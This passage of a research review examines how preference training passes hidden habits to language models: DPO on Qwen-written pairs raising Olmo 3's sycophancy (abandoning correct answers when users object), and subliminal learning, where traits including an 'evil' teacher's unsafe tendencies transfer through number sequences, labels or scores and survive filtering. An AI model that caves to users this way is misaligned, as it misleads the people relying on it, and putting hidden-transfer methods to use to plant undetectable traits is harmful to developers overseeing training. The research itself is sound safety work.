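| Same, worst response always rejected | 57.4 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Data from a single pair of models beat the older data from many models here and matched the best judged data. Using better models and a better judge did not improve results at first. The Olmo 3 developers suspect that the newer models were all so good that there was little contrast within pairs. Adding weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one restored the contrast.

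The final data for the Instruct version contained about 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. The two main sources worked better together than alone. But more than two-thirds of the combined data's advantage over the Qwen pairs alone came from a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

Several differences may explain the conflict with Curci and colleagues:

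- **Amount of training.** The Olmo 3 developers varied the number of pairs and found that scores on some benchmarks stopped rising after 75,000 to 100,000. Curci and colleagues always trained on 128,000 and varied the learning rate instead. Their students often did best at the lower rates, which suggests that too much training on these pairs was harmful. This can't explain the good results of Geng and colleagues, who used about 265,000 prompts.
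- **Strength of the student.** The Olmo 3 student scored 65.5 on the MATH benchmark before DPO and 79.1 after training on the Qwen pairs. The Olmo-2 1B student started at 14.6 on a subset of the same problems and got slightly worse. A stronger student may learn more from the difference between a good solution and a bad one.
- **Sampling.** Curci and colleagues generated responses at a temperature of 0.2. This keeps each model close to its likeliest wording, which probably makes its habits more regular and widens the gap between $p_c$ and $p_r$.
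- **Benchmarks.** Almost half of the Olmo 3 student's gain from the Qwen pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues didn't use. Without it, the Qwen pairs still beat the Olmo 2 data, by 3.6 points to 2.6.

The results partly agree on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows formatting instructions. The Qwen pairs lowered the Olmo 3 student's score from 83.2 to 78.6. In the Olmo-2 1B experiment, single pairs left the score about the same, while the original data raised it by 7.8 points. But single pairs did raise the score of Geng and colleagues' student.

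Lee and colleagues distinguish the gap in capability between two writers from the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. The quality gap can vary enormously among pairs from the same two writers, so two experiments with similar writers but different prompts could train a student on pairs with quite different quality gaps. None of the comparisons above measured the quality gap within each pair.

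### More sycophancy after DPO

A student model can also pick up a habit without much change in its benchmark scores. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then replied with one of eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?" They scored each model by how often it switched to a wrong answer.

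Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Two new copies of the SFT model were each trained on part of the DPO data to find the source of the increase. The copy trained on the Qwen pairs switched 38.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the copy trained on judged pairs.

They then had other models write responses to the same prompts and trained a new copy on each set. The table shows half of these runs, with the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the responses.

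| Chosen and rejected writers | Writers' rates | Log of the ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | – | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Olmo-2 7B, 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Olmo-2 32B, 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
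| Qwen3 14B, 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Blank and colleagues explain the pattern through the DPO reward. When one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers assign to a response $y$. For sycophantic responses, this is roughly the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates. A writer that gives in 13.6% of the time does so more than twenty times as often as one that gives in 0.6% of the time, even though 13.6% isn't an especially high rate. Across all the runs, the log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

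That figure depends heavily on the 0.6B model, which hardly ever gives in. Among the ten runs without it, the log ratio explains only about 20% of the variation, by a rough calculation from the published rates, partly because those ratios cover a much narrower range. Two of the Qwen runs contradict the explanation. The 14B model was slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, yet choosing its responses doubled the student's rate, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses halved it. The student may be learning some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models. The Olmo-2 runs fit the explanation better, because there the smaller model was more sycophantic and choosing its responses raised the student's rate.

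The contrast between responses mattered more than the chosen responses alone. SFT on the chosen responses from the full DPO dataset raised the rate to only 21.3%, while six other training methods that use contrasts raised it to between 32% and 45%.

The pairs contained no visible examples of the behaviour. Only 4% involved conversations with several turns, and a search found eleven in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A judge model found agreement with the user's views slightly more often in rejected responses than chosen ones. Yet the effect rose steadily from 14.3% with 10,000 Qwen pairs to 33.0% with 100,000.

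The released model is an example of inheritance through preference pairs, but not from a weaker teacher, because Qwen3 32B is much larger than the 7B student. The run with Qwen3 4B and 0.6B is closer to that case because both writers were smaller than the student, although the 4B model scored higher than the student on the same multiple-choice test. Training on these pairs more than doubled how often the student gave in, from an original rate of 12.5%, even though the 4B model, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in only 6.7% of the time. A researcher who had checked only the 4B model would have expected the student's sycophancy to fall.

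### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a different conclusion from many of the same models. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each stage of training with three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** challenges correct answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations.
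- **The Perez benchmark** measures how often a model sides with a user who has stated an opinion.
- **ELEPHANT** measures how often a model flatters or excuses users who ask for personal advice.

In every case, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The stage that produced the main increase varied by benchmark. Olmo 3's ELEPHANT score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during SFT. On SycEval, the base model gave in most often, at 78.4%, and SFT lowered the rate. Olmo 3's largest increase on the Perez benchmark came from reinforcement learning after DPO.

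Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they computed the average difference in internal activity between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each training example pointed in that direction. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples on average, and Olmo 3 was trained on 17 times as many SFT examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets.

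This second analysis is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. For Olmo 3, the two highest-scoring datasets were maths word problems and Python exercises, which suggests that the direction partly tracks something other than sycophancy. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activations also barely made its answers more sycophantic. The volume of sycophantic text matters less for DPO than for SFT, because whatever the chosen and rejected responses share cancels out of the DPO loss. The difference between them is more relevant, and chosen responses scored slightly higher for all three models.

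### Comparing the two sets of measurements

The table gives sycophancy scores for Olmo 3 7B, in percent. The first two rows come from Blank and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges that name no other answer | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Challenges that name a wrong answer | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| SycEval, maths | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
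| SycEval, medicine | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Opinions (Perez) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The reported increase from 12.5% to 31.6% covers only challenges in which the user suggests no other answer. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in almost every time after SFT, so the rate could hardly rise further. Similarly, on SycEval, DPO raised the rate on maths, where it started lower, and reduced it on medicine, where it was already high. The two groups' results for Olmo 3 are therefore compatible. Most of the model's sycophancy under strong pressure existed before DPO, and DPO made it give in more often under mild pressure.

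The results on the two tests also agree for Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from many models and a judge. DPO reduced its sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0% on the mild challenges and from 50.9% to 45.1% on SycEval. When Blank and colleagues retrained the same SFT model on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, using the Tülu prompts, the rate on the mild challenges rose to 27.0%.

This retraining is more useful evidence for choosing which model writes the pairs, because Yang and colleagues measured each developer's existing pipeline without changing the writers. Their results do show that preference training isn't the only possible source of a student's biases. A researcher who finds that a student is sycophantic after training on a small model's pairs should first check how sycophantic it was before that training.

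### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Matched length.** Both sources of Olmo 3's preference data favoured long answers. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and conversation prompts, the Olmo 3 developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens, a looser version of the five-word limit in Diverse-NS. The model's answers became much shorter. Its maths scores fell at first, but it ended up better after reinforcement learning. Matching lengths removes only one bias, and the pairs from the Olmo-2 writers worked poorly even though they were balanced for length.

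**Mixed writers.** Curci and colleagues tested two larger pools of writers without a judge. The first combined seven of the eight models from their single pairs, and the chosen response always came from a larger model. The second used nine models, ranked by their scores on maths, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. The table averages the published changes for four students.

| Pairs | Instruction following | Other six benchmarks | All seven |
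|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, average of five | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Seven models | +2.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Nine models | +6.6 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Original data, with a judge | +9.5 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

The pool of nine models raised the overall average for three of the four students, but all of the improvement was in instruction following. This may be partly because the ranking used the same instruction-following benchmark and so favoured models that follow instructions well. The pool of seven models is a cleaner test of mixing models, and it helped only a little.

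**Judged pairs.** Data from many writers and a judge gave the best benchmark results in the experiments by Curci and colleagues and less sycophancy in those by Blank and colleagues. Neither set of experiments separates the judge's effect from that of the varied writers. A judge can also add biases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model with a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a copy trained with a judge instructed to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

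Filtering out the pairs that seem most responsible for sycophancy hasn't reduced it. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that changed the model's internal activity in the same direction as DPO had, but the student remained as sycophantic as before. The sycophancy came from small effects across too many pairs for filtering to help. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses almost eliminated it, but the student's accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

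Blank and colleagues recommend choosing two writers with similar levels of sycophancy. Deshpande and colleagues go further and use one model to write both drafts, so most of that model's habits should appear equally in both. Their method can still pass on anything the rewriting prompt changes by accident. They didn't test their students for sycophancy.

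## Traits that pass through data showing no sign of them

Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic after training on preference pairs that contained no visible sycophancy. Subliminal learning is a stranger example: a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention or visibly show it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, using sequences of numbers. The effect can be very strong when the teacher and student are copies of one model. It is much weaker, and often undetectable, when they differ in size, so it probably adds little risk when a small model writes preference pairs for a larger one. The risk is greater when the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities.

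### The number-sequence experiment

Most later studies follow the 2025 design, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe in detail:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
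3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, goes through SFT on the remaining sequences without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

After this training, the student often answers "cat", even though a person reading the sequences would find nothing about animals in them.

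### One Qwen teacher and five sizes of student

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference passes between models of different sizes in the same family. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the sequences under the cat prompt, and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes trained on them. The table shows how often each student model answered "cat".

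| Student | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% | +0.2 |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% | +0.5 |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% | −3.7 |
| 7B, same model as the teacher | 2.0% | 67.7% | +65.7 |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% | +0.7 |

The 14B row is the closest to a 7B teacher and a 13B student. By a rough calculation, its rise of 0.7 points is slightly more than sampling noise in 5,000 answers would usually produce. But the 3B student's score fell by five times as much, so training on numbers can evidently shift a preference by a few points for reasons other than the teacher's trait. The table compares each student with the same model before training, but a copy trained on a neutral teacher's numbers would have been a better control.

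The test covered one animal and one teacher, and the standard dataset in these experiments had only 10,000 sequences. A test of this size would miss weak transfer that can appear with more data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million sequences from a Qwen2.5 7B teacher with the cat prompt. The Llama student named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent of its answers afterwards. A Qwen2.5 7B student trained on the same data named it in 57% to 80%. A 14B student might also show a small gain with that much data.

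### Transfer across sizes in base models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models of different sizes and even different architectures. They worked with small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and tried two ways of training the student.

In the first, the student trained on a biased teacher's number sequences, as in the 2025 design. Tang and colleagues repeated this with many training settings and measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name. They then counted the students that scored higher than all the controls, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

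| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, either direction | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the second row, which represents 1,703 students, because random relabelling of the runs would produce more than 401 only one time in twenty. Some students gained a great deal, up to 44.8 points, but more than four-fifths of the students in that row didn't beat every control, and the median gain excludes them. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to follow long training that made the student worse at modelling ordinary text.

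These results are therefore compatible with the Qwen table. Tang and colleagues searched many settings for any transfer between model sizes, while Blank and colleagues measured how much transfer occurred in what appears to be a single setting, where a typical gain of one or two points would be hard to see.

The second method, which used soft labels, worked more reliably. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position. Training on synthetic documents had made the teachers favour bears, and a filter removed text about bears from the student's training data. The preference still passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Pythia 160M passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B but acquired little of it from any of them, so transfer worked better from the small model to the larger ones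 than in the other direction.

However, soft labels can show the trait even when the text doesn't. If the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability than usual, the student trains on that probability whether or not the word appears. To test this, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names from the loss. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear. Almost no transfer remained from the 160M model to the 410M model. Most of the transfer between those two sizes was therefore a direct signal about the animal's name, which is different from a preference hidden in numbers.

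### Preference labels from a biased judge

A preference label contains far less information than a teacher's text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether labels alone could pass on a preference in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026). The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote number sequences without a special prompt. The judge, which had a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas, determined which sequence in each pair was chosen.

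Each student then answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, with phoenix and penguin as extra options. The researchers compared each student with a control student whose judge had no animal in its prompt. They also trained a copy with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. If the labels transmit the preference, swapping them should push the student away from the animal.

| Animal | DPO, original labels | DPO, swapped labels | Difference with DPO | Difference with SFT |
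|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 1.22 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 2.26 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

The second and third columns show changes relative to the control. Magistrali and colleagues don't state a unit, but the changes are probably in percentage points, because the scores come from answer probabilities.

For cats and lions, swapping the labels gives good evidence that their direction mattered, because both copies trained on the same sequences. The effect is also large for so little information. By comparison, students trained on a biased teacher's number sequences gained 6.52 for cats and 1.40 for lions on the same questions. For pandas, DPO on the labels had almost no effect. A second round of labelling and training widened the SFT differences and narrowed the DPO differences for all three animals.

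The labels in the table came from the judge's internal probabilities. When the same prompted judge stated its choice in words, the preference didn't transfer in the expected direction. The student trained on the original labels favoured the animal more than the student trained on the swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. No effect would give about 50%. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary practice, since judge models usually answer in words, but less so about Tao and Li's 125M labeller, whose labels also came from probabilities. That labeller was, however, a different model from most of its students and far smaller than any of them.

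### Scores in reinforcement learning

A judge can also guide a student during reinforcement learning by scoring its responses. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had the student write eight strings of invented syllables or numbers at a time. A judge scored each string, and training raised the probability of strings that scored above their group's average. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. In the main experiments, each judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal.

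To separate the effect of the judge's preference from other effects of training, they ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, using a judge that preferred a different animal each time. They tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of string and pair of animals, and excluded two because too many strings broke the rules. They established that the preference transferred in 18 of the remaining 46.

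The effects were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the two runs, and by about 18% at most. The animals that students named shifted in only two of the combinations, which is weak evidence given how many were tested.

Kim and Choi give a formula for when a judge's preference should reach the student. In the first training step, the push towards the judge's animal is approximately proportional to

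$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(d(c),\, k(c)\big)$$

where $c$ is a string the student has written. $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' scores for it, after standardising the scores within each group. $k(c)$ measures how much the string's probability rises when the student shifts towards the first animal. The preference passes only if the judge favours strings that are linked to the animal inside this particular student.

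This explains why a different judge has little effect. Judges built on other models also scored strings differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different strings, and their score differences never correlated above 0.12 with those of the student's own judge. None of the 46 combinations with judges from another family met the criterion for transfer. Nor did any of 16 tests with 8B judges, some of which came from the student's own family. Kim and Choi didn't test a smaller judge from the student's family, but the formula gives no reason to expect a stronger effect from one.

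They also used copies of the student's model as judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had clearly shifted in six of twelve combinations, but in two of those six it had moved away from the judge's preference. So a developer who knew about a judge's hidden trait still couldn't safely assume which way the student would move.

### The dispute over mechanism

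Researchers disagree about how meaningless numbers can carry a preference. Blank and colleagues attribute it to a steering vector, which is a fixed change to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text. They calculated the average change that the cat prompt makes:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations and $x$ is a request to continue a list of numbers. Removing $v$ from the teacher as it wrote meant that students trained on its sequences acquired almost none of the preference. Adding $v$ to a teacher without the cat prompt caused students to acquire it. Training also shifted the student's activations in a direction similar to $v$, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

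On this account, $v$ makes a model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can imitate those numbers by learning $v$, which also makes it favour cats. The link between cats and particular numbers happens to come from one model's parameters, so there is no reason to expect a model of another size to learn a preference for cats from the same sequences.

Nief and colleagues instead call subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the story experiment also used. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that scales the update for each parameter.

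Feng and colleagues show that these limits depended on the training settings. Low ranks need a higher learning rate. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent worked with 100,000 different sequences but not with 10,000 repeated many times. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia 160M when they combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent.

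Their explanation is regularization, meaning anything in training that favours simple changes to a model over complicated ones. A student can fit a small set of sequences by memorising them. If it has few parameters to adjust, or too many sequences to memorise, it is easier to make a single change that accounts for all of them, and that change may include a general preference for cats. As this predicts, penalising large weight changes made high-rank students acquire preferences that they otherwise missed.

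The claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA therefore looks wrong. The other two accounts are fairly compatible, because a steering vector describes what the student learns and regularization helps explain when it learns it. In most of the low-rank students that Feng and colleagues examined, one or two directions in the weight update carried nearly all of the preference, as the steering account would predict. But that account predicts less well which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences for rabbits and frogs, for which steering had also failed, yet both preferences transferred strongly at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate.

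Developers often use small, tightly constrained updates to limit side effects, but these results suggest that such updates can increase hidden transfer. The 13B student in the story experiment was trained at rank 16, which is low enough to favour hidden transfer, but on only 3,000 pairs.

### The added risk from a smaller teacher

When a 7B model writes preference pairs for a 13B model, a hidden signal like those in number sequences probably adds little to the risk from visible differences. In the closest test, the 14B student's score changed by less than a point. By comparison, preference pairs from two small Qwen3 models raised Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy by more than 15 points.

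The story experiment also suggests that the gain in variety within responses came through the content and style of the stories rather than a hidden signal. The 7B and 8B models trained on stories they had written themselves under a special prompt, which is close to the conditions for subliminal learning. If much of their gain had come through a hidden signal, the 13B student should have gained less, because its stories came from another model, but it gained about as much.

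A copy of the student could therefore be a riskier teacher than a smaller model. Researchers need such a copy to write preference pairs for a control run. In that run, any unwanted effect of the rewriting prompt could reach the student more easily than in the run with the smaller teacher.

The exception is training on a small model's probabilities. Pythia 160M passed its preference to much larger models this way, mostly through the probabilities of animal names. The method of Zhu and colleagues gives the student less information, because it copies a small model's change in probability for whole responses and provides no separate probabilities for words that the responses don't contain. It is unclear how much of a hidden preference this method would pass on.

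### Why filtering may not be enough

Filtering data for visible signs of a trait can't catch a signal that has none. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers a biased teacher model generated with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. In Pythia 160M, between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained. No single sequence in such a dataset looks suspicious, because the signal lies in number frequencies across thousands of sequences.

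Faint clues to a trait can survive filtering in ordinary text. Feng and colleagues re-examined a dataset of answers to everyday instructions from which other researchers had removed references to Catholicism, the teacher model's preference, and found that some hints remained. When they generated new data and filtered it more strictly, students trained at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. Different models can pick up such clues, which may be why hidden preferences cross between model families more easily in ordinary text than in numbers. Stories and chat responses are ordinary text, so the number experiments, which showed weak transfer between model sizes, may understate the risk for them.

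Preference data can pose the same problem even when no biased model wrote the responses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that selecting preference pairs from an existing dataset can pass a trait to unrelated models.

A pilot on a small dataset can also give false reassurance. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sequences a student trained on. With 1,000 sequences, the teacher's favourite animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals, and a student whose teacher favoured tigers might favour lions instead. With 40,000, it did so for 14 of the 16. They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and had it write only numbers. Its students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after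 10,000 sequences and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A pilot with 3,000 preference pairs may therefore be a poor guide to a run with 200,000.

How often a trait appears also depends on the system prompt used in the test. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Developers should therefore test a student with its training prompt as well as others.

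Hu and colleagues propose examining the data before training by searching for a system prompt that would make a dataset's responses as probable as possible, since the teacher's prompt should explain them best. On number sequences from Qwen2.5 7B, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also worked on some datasets that had not changed a student's preferences, so it can reveal a trait that testing the trained student would miss. A developer could run it on a small model's preference pairs, but its success with a prompted love of cats doesn't show that it would find a subtler habit the model learned in training.
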